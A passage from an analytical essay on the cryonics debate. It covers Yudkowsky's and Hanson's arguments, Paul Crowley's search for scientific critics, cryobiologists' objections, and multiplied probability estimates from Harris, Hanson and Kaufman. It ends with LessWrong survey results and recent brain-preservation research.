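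He added that cryonics was a good deal at current prices even with a 5 per cent chance of working, at least for someone with a typical American income who would enjoy a future world. He attributed this claim to standard health economics but did not show the calculation. An early commenter worried more about the procedure. The brain starts to degenerate after several minutes without oxygen, the paperwork can take hours, and the technicians had little practice, having frozen only about a hundred people.

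Yudkowsky's post, *You Only Live Twice*, compares freezing a person to a poor attempt at erasing a hard drive. A specialist with the right microscope can still read a drive that has been overwritten with zeros, he wrote, so the only secure way to destroy the data is to burn the drive. He argued that filling a person with protective chemicals and cooling them slowly is likewise not a secure way to erase them. One commenter replied that the microscope shows which bits were once on the disk but not their order. Another asked for positive evidence that memories survive death and freezing, and do not depend on activity that stops. Someone later cited an operation in which surgeons chill a patient and stop the circulation, and the patient recovers. That is good evidence that a person can survive a pause in brain activity, but the operation does not involve freezing.

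Yudkowsky also wrote that not signing up for cryonics signals that you have lost hope in the future and stopped valuing your own life. He paid $120 a year for membership of the Cryonics Institute and $180 for life insurance, and he considered the decision so easy at that price that it tested a person's reasoning. He guessed that at most a quarter of the thousand or so members worldwide had joined for systematically rational reasons. He took this as an upper limit on how many people on Earth reliably get easy questions right, although most people had never considered the question.

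Yudkowsky went further in January 2010, in *Normal Cryonics*, after a gathering in Florida for young people who had signed up. They struck him as ordinary couples, scientists and sound technicians, some with children who had been members since birth. Yudkowsky, whose younger brother had died, wrote that the sight tore his heart out. He then wrote that anyone who could afford to sign up their children but didn't was "a lousy parent". He exempted only families choosing between textbooks and food. He gave no probability that the procedure would work.

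The same post contains a better argument, which he called a conformity reversal test. If everyone at the office had cryonics, hardly anyone would cancel it to save $300 a year. This suggests that reluctance comes partly from not wanting to be odd. But people also keep paying for useless things when everyone around them does, so the test cannot show whether the mistake is refusing cryonics when it is rare or keeping it when it is common.

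### Possible, worth the price, and irrational to refuse

These posts do not distinguish between three claims that need different evidence: that revival is possible, that it is likely enough to be worth the price, and that people who refuse cryonics are irrational.

Whether revival is possible depends on what is left in the frozen brain. Supporters use the term information-theoretic death for damage so thorough that no technology, however advanced, could work out the brain's original state. They argue that current preservation probably avoids this. If they are right, revival is possible in principle, but any one person's chances could still be poor. Hanson thought the science would probably work, but he usually put the overall chance at around 5 per cent, mainly because he doubted that small, unpopular organisations would survive for a century or two. When he wrote that most people who die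 today "didn't have to die", he was describing what a society committed to cryonics could do.

Whether cryonics is worth its price depends on the value of revival as well as its probability. Signing up is worthwhile if p × V is greater than C, where p is the chance of success, V is what revival is worth to the person in money, and C is the total cost. Yudkowsky's $300 a year comes to $15,000 over fifty years, so at a 5 per cent chance of success V has to exceed $300,000, a low threshold for a second life. Other people faced higher prices. One healthy 40-year-old man reported a quote of $1,900 a year for a $200,000 policy. In *Would You Like Another Plate of This?*, Mike Darwin, a veteran of the cryonics movement, guessed that whole-body preservation with Alcor, the more expensive of the two main American providers, costs someone who joins at 35 between $500,000 and $750,000. His estimate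 includes what the money could have earned elsewhere, which the $15,000 leaves out. On his figures, at the same 5 per cent chance, V has to be at least $10 million. Hanson's conclusion is therefore doubtful at the highest of these prices, though it is easy to accept at the lowest.

Showing that refusal is irrational takes even more, because a person has to want what cryonics offers. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, an economist, did not want to be an emulation. He wrote on Econlib in 2010 that Hanson would be right to sign up for a 5 per cent chance of ten more healthy years. But if cryonics offered a 5 per cent chance of a computer simulation and a one-in-a-million chance of reviving Hanson himself, Caplan thought it would be an undue burden on the family. A commenter doubted that the two chances could differ by a factor of 50,000, since a society able to simulate a frozen brain could probably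 soon repair one. That is a fair objection to the numbers, but it does not address Caplan's view of what counts as survival. He had complained on Econlib in 2009 that he raised this with one advocate, who told him such questions weren't interesting.

In the comments on *Normal Cryonics*, another reader said she did not want to wake up without her friends. When someone tried to argue her out of it, she answered that this was her preference, not a mistake in planning how to satisfy her preferences. Yudkowsky's claim that refusing cryonics shows a loss of hope does not allow for her answer.

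Some refusals do look unreasoned. Steve Harris, a physician and Alcor member, described in the same thread a magazine contest for the best essay on why the writer wanted to be frozen. The prize was free membership, but the winner could not bring himself to sign up.

### Crowley's search

Paul Crowley, a British blogger and LessWrong reader, was considering paying £25 a month for cryonics when he began looking for someone to talk him out of it. He reported the results on 7 February in *A survey of anti-cryonics writing* (Crowley 2010). Cryonics sounded plausible to him, but he noted that a sand-powered tank had sounded plausible to the American general who asked the physicist Richard Feynman for one. He wanted a critic who rebutted the advocates' claims one at a time, as the blogger Tim Lambert did with the claims of people who denied global warming.

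He searched Google, PubMed and Google Scholar, and asked on LessWrong. The best-known article he found was by the sceptic Michael Shermer, who compared a frozen brain to thawed strawberries, in which ice has burst the cells and turned the fruit to mush. Ben Best, who ran the Cryonics Institute, had replied that ice forms mostly outside the cells, and that cryonics organisations now use vitrification, in which chemicals replace much of the water so that tissue hardens like glass with little ice. The medical watchdog site Quackwatch quoted Shermer's comparison, and the Skeptic's Dictionary also wrote of a "mushy brain". The most detailed essay was by someone called "Invisible Flan", who cited sources without listing them. Invisible Flan explained in the comments that November that the essay had been a high-school assignment.

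Crowley also wrote to every public critic whose address he could find. Only Shermer replied out of the first four, and he recommended three authors. Two were cryonics advocates, and the third thought cryonics was technically feasible. Crowley approached three more scientists, including the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, who answered that much about the structure of memory was still unknown but knew of no technical article against cryonics.

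Crowley concluded that apparently nobody had studied the advocates' claims in detail, still considered cryonics pseudoscience, and written a rebuttal of anything the advocates actually said. He called this second-order evidence, meaning evidence about what experts say rather than about brains. By that autumn he was telling commenters that cryonics did not seem inherently kooky and pretty clearly offered a significantly better chance of survival than burial or cremation, and he later signed up.

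### What the cryobiologists had said

In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology, whose members study living things at low temperatures, passed a by-law barring cryonicists from joining. Its board judged the prospects of reviving a frozen human to be "infinitesimally low" but published no detail to support this, as Crowley pointed out in *An open letter to scientific critics of cryonics* (Crowley 2010). Arthur Rowe and Peter Mazur, two leading cryobiologists, had both spoken against cryonics in brief remarks to interviewers. Yet advocates could quote Mazur on storage, because he had written that molecules hardly move at storage temperatures except over geological time. The two sides disagreed about damage before and during cooling, and about repair.

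John Bischof answered Crowley's email almost at once. *More on anti-cryonics writing* (Crowley 2010) quotes him as saying that cryobiologists consider cryonics a "faith based approach" and that what matters is whether tissue is dead or alive when it is frozen. He did not think he could clarify this further. This is a serious objection for cells, which must normally be alive when frozen to live after thawing. Advocates answer that they do not expect the tissue to recover unaided, and that a dead brain may still hold a readable structure.

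David Pegg, who had helped draft the by-law, did not reply to Crowley, but he gave his reasons on BBC radio in July 2011. Crowley transcribed his remarks on the same blog that carries *Martinenaite and Tavenier on cryonics*. Pegg said that future doctors would have to bring back the dead, cure whatever had killed them and undo the damage from preservation. Single cells survive freezing, but ice destroys the structure of an organ such as a kidney. He called cryonics "frankly just premature", much milder than "infinitesimally low". Crowley replied that cryonics providers had used vitrification for a decade, and that a rabbit had lived for 48 days on a single kidney that researchers had vitrified and rewarmed.

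The best exchange on the evidence took place in Crowley's comment section. Chris Patil, a biologist who had written a sceptical blog post, said that the rabbit studies used tiny samples and dwelt on rare successes. The promising results with brain tissue came from very thin slices that were alive when the experiment began. He had also read *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford, and thought that none of its proposed scanning methods could produce a full molecular description of a brain. He noticed that the brain features that would be impossible to scan were the ones the report judged unlikely to matter. Crowley answered that long-term memory probably depends on lasting changes in shape, which would be easier to preserve, but neither of them could prove the point.

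In October a researcher from 21st Century Medicine, posting as bgwowk, defended the company's kidney work. He wrote that eight kidneys cooled to −45°C had given consistent results, but acknowledged that the one success at −130°C, where the organ turns to glass, was a single case. He also conceded that neither the kidneys nor the slices revealed much about a whole human brain. The relevant experiments were on whole rabbit brains, which had vitrified without structural damage from ice but were not expected to function afterwards. He agreed with Patil that cryonicists tend to underestimate how hard repair would be, and thought it would take centuries.

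### What the silence was worth

Crowley's evidence was mostly about missing articles, and a missing article can mean that experts have no objection or that they never looked. Bayes's rule shows how much this matters. The silence multiplies the odds that cryonics is technically sound by

P(silence | sound) / P(silence | unsound).

The probability that experts would stay silent about a sound practice cannot exceed 1. Their silence can therefore raise the odds that a practice is sound at most fivefold if they would leave an unsound one alone 20 per cent of the time, and by only about a tenth if they would do so 90 per cent of the time.

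Crowley had the lower figure in mind, because scientists have written volumes against homeopathy and creationism. But both have millions of followers, whereas cryonics had about a thousand paying members. A commenter named Maxine added that critics of homeopathy believe they are saving lives, while critics of cryonics would only save some people money and spare them false hope. Patil's experience supports her. After a few exchanges he withdrew, saying he would probably never have time to engage with the subject properly, and another commenter told him "Shame on you". The founder of Quackwatch wrote back that he was not interested in further involvement.

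Crowley reasonably answered that people who cared enough to pass a by-law and speak to newspapers could have written a few pages. Pegg, at least, had seen the detailed case. Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer who wrote the best-known technical argument for cryonics, told Crowley that he had sent Pegg an early copy and that a cryonics magazine had printed their correspondence in 1993. So not every critic stayed silent out of ignorance. The by-law also makes the experts' public hostility harder to interpret, since a member who changed his mind would have had to keep quiet or leave.

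The criticism that followed Crowley's request is stronger evidence. Within two weeks his friend David Matthewman had criticised the emulation report in detail. He wrote that the report called for a resolution of about 5 nanometres, but that much of its discussion covered methods a hundred times coarser, and that a beam fine enough for such detail may damage the sample. Another friend, Doug Clow, who had a chemistry degree, thought that emulating a particular dead person's brain was probably impossible. Neither was a cryobiologist, but both found substantial objections as soon as someone gave them a reason to read the material. In December 2010 two students at Roskilde University in Denmark, Evelina Martinenaite and Juliette Tavenier, finished a 57-page critique. They concluded that nobody could preserve a whole human body with current technology without severe damage. Crowley praised it as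 by far the most serious attempt yet, but answered that cryonicists already agreed about the damage. The students had not asked whether the information in the brain survived that damage.

Nobody had shown that it did not survive, which was enough to answer critics who called the idea absurd, but not enough to make success likely. Merkle wrote that hesitating to dismiss cryonics "is not a ringing endorsement". The gap in the literature may also show how isolated the case for cryonics is from established fields such as cryobiology, and *The stakes of deathlessness*, a page from TORCH at the University of Oxford, cites Crowley's survey as evidence of this isolation.

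### Dissent on LessWrong

Some LessWrong members who took cryonics seriously objected to how others promoted it. "Abnormal Cryonics", a May 2010 post, complained that people on the forum had begun to treat signing up as being as obviously correct as continental drift. The post argued that cryonics might turn out to have been the best choice, but it was far from clear that it was the best use of someone's time and money. One participant admitted that people often use such arguments to excuse a feeling of disgust, but said they still seemed valid.

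Hanson then tried to show that cryonics was good for other people too. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked why anyone would buy it when they could save someone else's life. In "Cryonics As Charity", published that July, Hanson answered that cryonics was an extreme case of a good that becomes cheaper and better as more people buy it. Most of the cost was for keeping a skilled team ready, and more customers could share that cost. The cost of liquid nitrogen depends on the surface area of the container. Doubling a container's length, width and depth lets it hold eight times as many people with only four times the surface, which halves the nitrogen cost per person. With millions of customers, he thought, freezing someone might cost a few thousand dollars, the organisations would be much more likely to survive, and more people would care about the distant future.

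Jonah Sinick, a LessWrong member who posted as multifoliaterose, replied in August with *Against Cryonics & For Cost-Effective Charity* (2010). He considered buying cryonics an understandable indulgence, like jewellery or restaurant meals, but thought nobody should present it as a duty. Alcor charged $80,000 to preserve a head and $150,000 for a whole body, while GiveWell estimated that the best health charities saved a life for about $1,000. To allow for harder lives in poor countries, Sinick assumed it would take $50,000 in aid to provide the equivalent of 40 years of a typical LessWrong member's life.

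He didn't do the calculation, but his figures make it possible. At a 5 per cent chance of success, $80,000 per person comes to $1.6 million per revival, which would buy 32 × 40 = 1,280 years of life through aid. A revived person would have to live at least that long for cryonics to match aid. For a young member who pays only $15,000 in total, this falls to 240 years. Supporters did expect very long lives after revival, so the result depends heavily on how long those lives would be. Jeff Kaufman, in *Cryonics as a Charity* (2012), later gave a reason to discount even a life of thousands of years. If the future has room for a limited number of emulated minds, reviving someone from the 21st century takes a place that a new person could have had.

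In the comments, Vladimir Nesov objected that Sinick had used current prices to rebut an argument about lowering them. Sinick accepted this and added a paragraph arguing that the stigma against cryonics was too strong for Hanson's millions of customers ever to appear, and that signing up strained marriages and friendships in the meantime. His reply is convincing about one more purchase in 2010, which could hardly have lowered the price, but less so against Hanson's claim about what mass adoption would achieve.

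Other commenters asked why Sinick had singled out cryonics, since a heart transplant costs about as much and nobody calls the patient selfish. Sinick said that a transplant lets someone go on contributing to society, and was told that many recipients are old and no longer productive. Yudkowsky argued that cryonics money does not come out of charity budgets. In his view, it becomes another regular bill, like car insurance, and people give up a slightly larger house to pay it. He also called cryonics a "gateway drug" to supporting the Institute, and suspected that Sinick's post would make readers feel guilty and give less. He challenged Sinick to find one person who had cancelled cryonics and sent the same amount to the Institute, which was a fair question about how people behave, though Yudkowsky had no data for his own answer either.

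### "Just believe you?"

One reader of that thread said he could not judge the claims about superhuman AI and nanotechnology on which the Institute relied. He asked Yudkowsky, "Just believe you?" It seemed to him that the whole argument rested on probability estimates that had no support except one another. Yudkowsky told him to keep reading the Sequences until his objections no longer seemed plausible.

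The complaint was aimed at the Institute and fits cryonics less well. Another commenter agreed that taking a somewhat non-mainstream community's word for things would be reckless, but thought "cryonics is worth a shot" was far easier to judge than LessWrong's views on quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky had published his premiums and linked to the providers' technical answers. Hanson had asked anyone who disagreed to speak up, and in 2009 he listed the factors behind his estimate so that Caplan could say what was missing.

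David Gerard, who was writing a critical article for the website RationalWiki, looked up some of the studies cited in Best's scientific justification of cryonics. He first called one of Best's claims a complete lie. On rereading, he thought Best had taken a finding that frozen cells did not look ruined and presented it as a finding that they were viable. Crowley urged him to publish that single discrepancy, because no critic had ever checked an advocate's words. Mike Darwin, in *Does Personal Identity Survive Cryopreservation?*, found that the providers' question-and-answer pages, some of which he had written, contained little more science than they had over a decade earlier.

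The complaint applies most strongly to what Yudkowsky wrote about people who refuse cryonics. A reader could look up the price of a policy and dispute Hanson's 5 per cent, but Yudkowsky gave no estimate with his remark about parents. A parent who doubted that cryonics would work learned from it only that he did not believe in their excuses.

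## Estimates of the chance that cryonics works, 1989 to 2026

Yudkowsky gave no number in that post, but other supporters of cryonics had been publishing estimates since 1989. Most of them listed everything that has to go right for revival, gave each step a probability given the earlier ones, and multiplied. The answers range from 85 per cent or more to less than one in a thousand. People disagreed about which steps to list, how closely the steps depend on each other, and whether freezing preserves enough of the brain.

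### The Warren equation

In *Will Cryonics Work?* (1989), Steve Harris, a physician and Alcor member, estimated the chance of success by multiplying 13 probabilities. He adapted the method from an equation by Dale Warren, a chemical engineer, which resembled the Drake equation that astronomers use to estimate how many alien civilisations we might detect. Harris counted revival as a success if some future ageless being had at least half of the frozen person's memories and felt like the same person. He gave each factor one value for his optimistic moods and another for his pessimistic ones. In his most pessimistic moments, he wrote, several factors were zero, which would make the overall chance zero.

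Harris based some of his values on data. Among past patients with known histories, 68 per cent had spent less than two hours warm and without circulation before cryonicists took over, and all patients since 1981 had. He therefore put the chance of getting a brain in time at 75 to 95 per cent. For other factors he had only an argument. He thought revival would need nanotechnology, meaning machines that repair cells from the inside, and he gave humanity and its frozen patients a 20 to 50 per cent chance of surviving its invention. He reasoned that if self-replicating machines were possible and safe, older civilisations should have visibly rebuilt whole star systems by now. The sky looks empty, so such machines may be impossible or may kill their inventors.

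The optimistic values multiply to 15 per cent and the pessimistic ones to 0.23 per cent. Harris pointed out that even 13 factors of 95 per cent each multiply to only 51 per cent. He still thought the pessimistic figure justified some effort. If revival brings 1,000 more years and an ordinary life lasts 75, the expected gain is 1,000/75 × 0.23 per cent, or about 3 per cent of an ordinary life, which is equivalent to half an hour of every waking day.

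Mike Perry, a computer scientist, replied in an appendix to the same article that Harris had multiplied the probabilities of events that tend to happen together. Seven of the 13 factors were about society, such as whether the cryonics organisation survives, whether cryonics stays legal and whether anyone permits revival. A society that stays rich and stable is more likely to meet all seven conditions. Harris's values for these factors multiply to between 0.8 and 18 per cent, while Perry judged them as a single problem and gave 39 to 86 per cent. Perry's overall range was 13 to 77 per cent. The two men nearly agreed on the technical factors (29 to 81 per cent for Harris, 34 to 89 for Perry), so almost all of the difference between their overall estimates came from how they handled dependence between factors.

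### Hanson's ten steps

Hanson published his own list, "Break Cryonics Down", in March 2009. Jeff Kaufman, who attended LessWrong meetups, later copied it into a spreadsheet, *Cryonics Probabilties*, alongside other people's estimates. The last column below gives the running product of the probabilities for each step.

| Hanson's step | Chance | Chance so far |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation survives and its technology keeps improving | 80% | 80% |
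| Cryonics organisations keep the person frozen throughout | 80% | 64% |
| Someone is willing and allowed to pay for revival | 80% | 51% |
| Brain science has workable models of the relevant cells | 50% | 26% |
| Ordinary freezing kept the details those models need | 80% | 20% |
| Cheap scanning can record those details | 80% | 16% |
| Software can reconnect most links across slices and cracks | 80% | 13% |
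| Cheap computers can run the whole brain in real time | 80% | 10% |
| Life as a simulation is worth living | 80% | 8% |
| The person today cares about the simulation as about a child | 80% | 7% |

The total is 6.7 per cent, or 1 in 15, close to the 5 per cent Hanson usually quoted. His colleague Bryan Caplan recalls in Bet On It's *What's Really Wrong With Cryonics* that when Hanson went through the equation with him after lunch, Hanson spent nearly all his time on the scientific steps. Some people doubted the last row. An economics blogger at Econlib had written in December 2008 that the chance of being physically revived was below one in a billion, and that a copy, however accurate, did not count. Someone who thinks this can accept Hanson's first nine numbers and still get a total near zero.

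The LessWrong user Roko gave a more hopeful estimate in *Rationality, Cryonics and Pascal’s Wager* (2009). He multiplied the chances of five steps to get 22.8 per cent: civilisation survives (50 per cent), the person is frozen quickly (80), freezing preserves the right structure (75), nothing destroys the body in storage (80), and someone revives the person into a pleasant society (95). He admitted that adding the chance of avoiding dementia before death, which he thought might be as low as 50 per cent, would cut the total sharply.

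### Kaufman's list of failures

Kaufman began estimating the chance that cryonics would work because other people had given him guesses without reasons. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), he writes that people from LessWrong guessed 1 in 2 and a friend guessed less than 1 in a million. He wanted an estimate so he could decide whether to sign up. He would have paid at most $10,000 a year for certain revival, and cryonics cost about $300 a year, so he needed a chance of at least 300/10,000, or about 1 in 33.

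He listed 31 ways to fail, from botched paperwork to a future in which nobody wants to run the simulation. He estimated each probability on the assumption that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. For example, his figure for his own cryonics company failing covered only cases where society had survived and at least one other company was still in business. When he posted the list on LessWrong as *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011), it gave a 99.82 per cent chance of failure, or a 1 in 567 chance of success.

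A user called jimrandomh sorted the 31 items into eight groups, called the result "wildly, wildly pessimistic", and supplied his own numbers.

| What goes wrong | jimrandomh | Kaufman |
|---|---|---|
| A technical obstacle nobody can overcome | 30% | 90% |
| Society collapses or humanity dies out | 25% | 44% |
| Society lets the person die or never revives them | 20% | 63% |
| Nobody freezes the person, or the brain is badly damaged first | 15% | 27% |
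| The cryonics company makes a mistake | 10% | 24% |
| A government bans cryonics or revival | 5% | 27% |
| There is more to a person than the brain | 5% | 20% |
| Anything else | 0% | 74% |
| **Total chance of failure** | **71%** | **99.8%** |

(jimrandomh wrote 56 per cent for Kaufman's chance of collapse or extinction, but that is the chance of avoiding both. Kaufman's own figures give 44.)

The "anything else" row has a surprisingly large effect. Kaufman had put an "other" item at the end of each part of his list. His total would have been about 1 in 150 without these items, and together they cut it to almost a quarter of that. jimrandomh gave this row zero because he thought the list was exhaustive, but another commenter objected that nobody can be sure of that.

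Writing the steps down let people correct Kaufman's estimates. One reader pointed out that frozen bodies warm up slowly, so a short power failure would not ruin them, and Kaufman lowered his estimate for accidental thawing from 40 per cent to 5. Another thought 6 per cent was too low for the chance that Kaufman would die where nobody could freeze him in time, and Kaufman asked whether 20 would be better. But his guesses also influenced other people's. When someone asked jimrandomh why he put the chance that there is more to a person than the brain as high as 5 per cent, he admitted he had started from Kaufman's 20.

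### Merkle's 85 per cent

*Will Cryonics Work?*, an article by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle with the same title as Harris's, puts the chance of success at 85 per cent or higher. Merkle cites the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had said at least 90 per cent. Merkle's figure assumes that there is no dystopian future, that the person is reasonably well preserved, and that people develop molecular nanotechnology more or less as expected and use it to revive the frozen. The main remaining risk is dementia, which he thought had about a 10 per cent chance of destroying a significant part of a person's memory before death.

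Those assumptions cover most of the items on the other lists, and Harris would have come close to Merkle's figure if he had made them too. If we assume preservation, social stability, legality, nanotechnology, an organisation that survives, and a future society that can afford to revive people and allows it, the remaining factors on Harris's list multiply to 92 per cent on his optimistic values and 64 per cent on his pessimistic ones. Merkle acknowledges that good preservation is perhaps the assumption most open to question, since relatives, doctors and coroners have blocked or delayed it. To decide whether to sign up, a reader also needs the probabilities that these assumptions hold.

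Merkle is right to warn against multiplying the probabilities as if the events were independent. A person's cryonics organisation can survive only if civilisation does, and if the organisation survives, someone will probably have the money for revival. Kaufman's method deals with this in principle by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. It works only if people estimating step 25 manage to imagine a world in which the previous 24 steps have all gone well.

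### Six people on a bus

In December 2012, on a bus back from New York, Kaufman tried the method on members of the Cambridge LessWrong meetup, as he describes in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012). He explained how the conditional probabilities worked and read out 24 questions. Everyone settled on an answer to each question before anyone spoke, and he tried to vary who answered first, to keep people from drifting towards each other's numbers.

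| Person | Chance that current preservation is not good enough | Overall odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 0% | 1 in 2 |
| Jim | 35% | 1 in 5 |
| Mick | 15% | 1 in 9 |
| Julia | 60% | 1 in 23 |
| Ben | 33% | 1 in 44 |
| Jeff Kaufman | 95% | 1 in 1,500 |

The middle column is where Kaufman differed most from the others. If he had answered 35 per cent, as Jim did, his chance of getting past that step would have risen from 5 per cent to 65, which is thirteen times as high. His total would then have been

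1/1,500 × 0.65/0.05 ≈ 1/115.

This answer explains most of the gap between Kaufman and Ben, whose total was 34 times as high, but less of the gap between Kaufman and Kelly, whose total was nearly a thousand times as high. Preservation accounts for a factor of 20 in the gap with Kelly, and the other 23 questions for a factor of about 50. Kaufman was also more pessimistic than the others about whether cryonics companies would survive, and whether anyone would develop the technology to read a frozen brain, pay for it or care. Even if he had been certain that preservation worked, his odds would have been 1 in 75, still too low for him to sign up.

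The mean of the six answers is about a 17 per cent chance of success, but this average is not much help because Kelly's answer alone accounts for 11 of the 17 percentage points.

In 2011 Kaufman had given preservation a 50 per cent chance of failing. He changed his mind after reading a LessWrong comment by kalla724, a neuroscientist who worked on the biochemistry of synapses, the junctions between brain cells. The neuroscientist saw no physically possible way to repair the damage, because much of the information about how strongly cells are connected is lost as soon as the membrane of the synapse is distorted. Kaufman asked his readers whether he was giving the comment too much weight.

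One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* argued that kalla724 had described damage that would be hard to repair in place, rather than a loss of information. Showing that information is lost would require showing that two brains with different memories would look the same, molecule for molecule, after freezing. Others replied that kalla724 had said the information was lost, and quoted the words "irretrievably lost". The commenters were arguing about what a specialist meant, and none of them had an experiment that could settle the dispute.

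### Long lists and very low numbers

Commenters in that thread also objected to the list itself. One called it an "unpacking" trick, because people give a higher total chance of failure when the ways to fail are divided more finely. Another calculated that if people refuse to give any step more than a 99 per cent chance of success, dividing a process into a hundred steps brings the estimated chance of success below 37 per cent, however safe the process is. Dividing up the ways to succeed has the opposite effect. Both commenters were describing an early form of what people later called the multiple-stage fallacy.

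The published estimates partly support the objection. The average step (the geometric mean) had an 82 per cent chance of going well in Kaufman's 2011 estimate, 76 per cent in Hanson's and 74 per cent in Roko's. Kaufman was the most optimistic about each step on average, but he had 31 steps, and his total was 38 times lower than Hanson's. His total could still be right, because each extra step may describe a real danger that a shorter list leaves out. As one person answered, people are usually too confident about long plans, and breaking the plans into steps corrects for this.

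In the 2009 thread under *Rationality, Cryonics and Pascal's Wager*, a commenter assigned only seven steps a probability of between 25 and 75 per cent each and multiplied them to get 3/2048, or about 1 in 700. The commenter guessed that this was, if anything, too high, and decided the money for cryonics was better spent on the family.

The reply was that such a low figure needs unusually careful support. The estimate of 3/2048 can be too high by at most 3/2048, but it could be too low by much more, since Hanson's figure of over 5 per cent is more than 100/2048. Someone deciding whether to sign up has to average over these possibilities. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that cryonics cannot work at all and a 10 per cent chance that Hanson's 5 per cent is right. The average is 0.5 per cent, more than three times the commenter's figure. A small chance of being badly wrong changes a moderate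 estimate less.

The commenter answered that if each of the seven figures is already an average over everything that might be true about that step, and the errors are independent, then the product is also the right average and there is no reason to raise it. This is mathematically correct, but the errors are probably not independent, because someone who is too gloomy about one step is probably too gloomy about the others. Suppose each of the seven steps has a true chance of either 10 or 90 per cent, and someone who can't tell which puts each at 50 per cent. The product is 0.8 per cent. But if all seven are high together or low together, the true average is about 24 per cent, thirty times as high. Perry had complained that Harris treated connected events as separate, and the commenter's argument treats connected errors the same way.

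The commenter who replied limited the argument against low probabilities to claims that sound fairly plausible or on which experts disagree, and exempted things like a major earthquake in one particular millisecond. Roko said he would give up on cryonics if someone convinced him that its chance of working was below 1 in 1,000.

### Veterans who doubted and signed up anyway

LessWrong's surveys asked members how likely cryonics was to work and whether they had signed up. Scott Alexander, who ran the surveys, noticed that veterans of the site gave lower estimates in 2012 even though they seemed more likely to have signed up. *Plastination versus Cryonics*, by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, gives the averages as 18 per cent for about 1,100 respondents and 12 per cent for 59 veterans.

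The 2013 survey showed the same pattern. According to Branwen's *LessWrong and cryonics*, newcomers put the chance that cryonics works at 21 per cent on average and experienced members put it at 15 per cent, a difference that was only marginally significant. None of the newcomers had signed up, compared with 13 per cent of experienced members, and 48 per cent of newcomers rejected the idea entirely, compared with a quarter of experienced members.

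Alexander thought that spending time on LessWrong made people more willing to take a bet with long odds when the expected value was good. The averages are consistent with this, since 15 and 21 per cent are both far above Kaufman's threshold of 1 in 33. People in either group who accepted Kaufman's reasoning about cost would have signed up, so something other than the estimate must have held the newcomers back. Other explanations also fit. Branwen suggested that the early members included more committed transhumanists with scientific training, while many later ones came through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Veterans had also had more time to complete the paperwork.

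Mitchell Porter, another member, objected that group averages can hide what individuals do. The veterans might be a mixture of a few optimists who sign up and many pessimists who do not. In the 2013 data, he found that veterans who had signed up gave cryonics a 26 per cent chance on average, while those who had not gave it 12 per cent. Among veterans, then, signing up went with higher estimates, as one would expect, and only the difference between the groups is puzzling.

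Branwen then combined the surveys from 2009 to 2014, leaving out people who said they had answered before. Of 3,920 responses, 2,517 included an estimate, sign-up status and karma, the score that members earn when others vote for their posts. The correlation between estimate and sign-up was 0.27. Karma had a correlation of 0.06 with sign-up and −0.04 with the estimate, so Alexander's pattern was present but tiny. Estimates also varied less among people with high karma, which Branwen took as evidence against the idea that they signed up only out of overconfidence. The average estimate in the combined data was 21 per cent, but the median was 10, and a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less.

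In July 2024, Hanson polled a wider audience on eight conditional steps and on the total chance, for a post called "Cryonics Chances" that Clark (2024) forwarded to a mailing list. The median total was 0.063 per cent, or about 1 in 1,600, close to Kaufman's figure from the bus. Respondents gave freezing an 8.5 per cent chance of saving enough information and cryonics organisations a 2.7 per cent chance of keeping people frozen for long enough. These medians are rough because they come from fitted curves. A reader of Overcoming Bias noticed that one of them was 109.5 per cent, which is possible because the type of curve Hanson used has no upper limit.

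Hanson thought his respondents were plainly wrong about some steps. They gave a 69 per cent chance of failure to each of the first two, dying in a way that allows freezing and then being frozen well, but he said that actual cases went much better. He also proposed using chemicals that lock proteins in place, which would let people store brains near room temperature without an organisation to top up the liquid nitrogen. If this lowered the chance of saving enough information from 8.5 to 5 per cent but raised the chance of lasting storage from 2.7 to 50 per cent, the overall chance of success would rise elevenfold.

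### New evidence on preservation

Researchers have since tested aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which combines chemical fixing with cold. They pump in aldehydes to bind the brain's proteins together, then add cryoprotectant and cool the brain to a glassy solid. The method won the Brain Preservation Foundation's prize for a small mammal's brain in 2016 and for a large mammal's in 2018, because it kept the fine wiring of the whole brain visible under an electron microscope. That answers part of Kaufman's doubt, at least for laboratory animals under good conditions. But nobody can warm up and restart a brain preserved this way, so revival would require scanning and emulating it, or repair far beyond present technology. In 2016 Kaufman added a note citing the biologist PZ Myers, who argued that physical structure alone is very likely not enough.

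Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*. They emailed researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, 33 of whom took part, and people listed in the abstracts of a large computational neuroscience conference, 279 of whom took part. They offered $75 or $20 for completing the survey. The key question was how likely it was that a brain successfully preserved with the aldehyde method would retain enough information "to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41 per cent.

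The answers behind that median had one peak near 10 per cent and another near 75. About 70 per cent of participants agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. But when asked what might be needed to read a memory besides a static snapshot of the brain, 46.5 per cent chose measurements of changing activity. Experts on memory did not answer very differently from the rest.

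Only 12 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second responded, and people who already found the subject interesting may have been more likely to do so. One author works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preservation. More importantly, the question was about *some* memories after a perfect procedure, whereas Harris wanted at least half. If we ignore these problems and replace the 5 per cent in Kaufman's 2012 list with 41, his total rises about eightfold, to roughly 1 in 180. Using the lower peak instead gives 1 in 750, and using the higher one gives 1 in 100.

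Doctors were less hopeful. Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife* describes a later survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues that asked more than 300 American physicians a similar question. They gave a median probability of 25.5 per cent that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for future revival.

Some experiments have tested function as well as structure. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, can remember what it learned before scientists froze it. One of the researchers who ran that experiment also co-wrote *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, which acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated the result and that it provides little direct evidence about mammals. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, reports that slices of rabbit hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, kept signs associated with long-term memory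 after cryopreservation.

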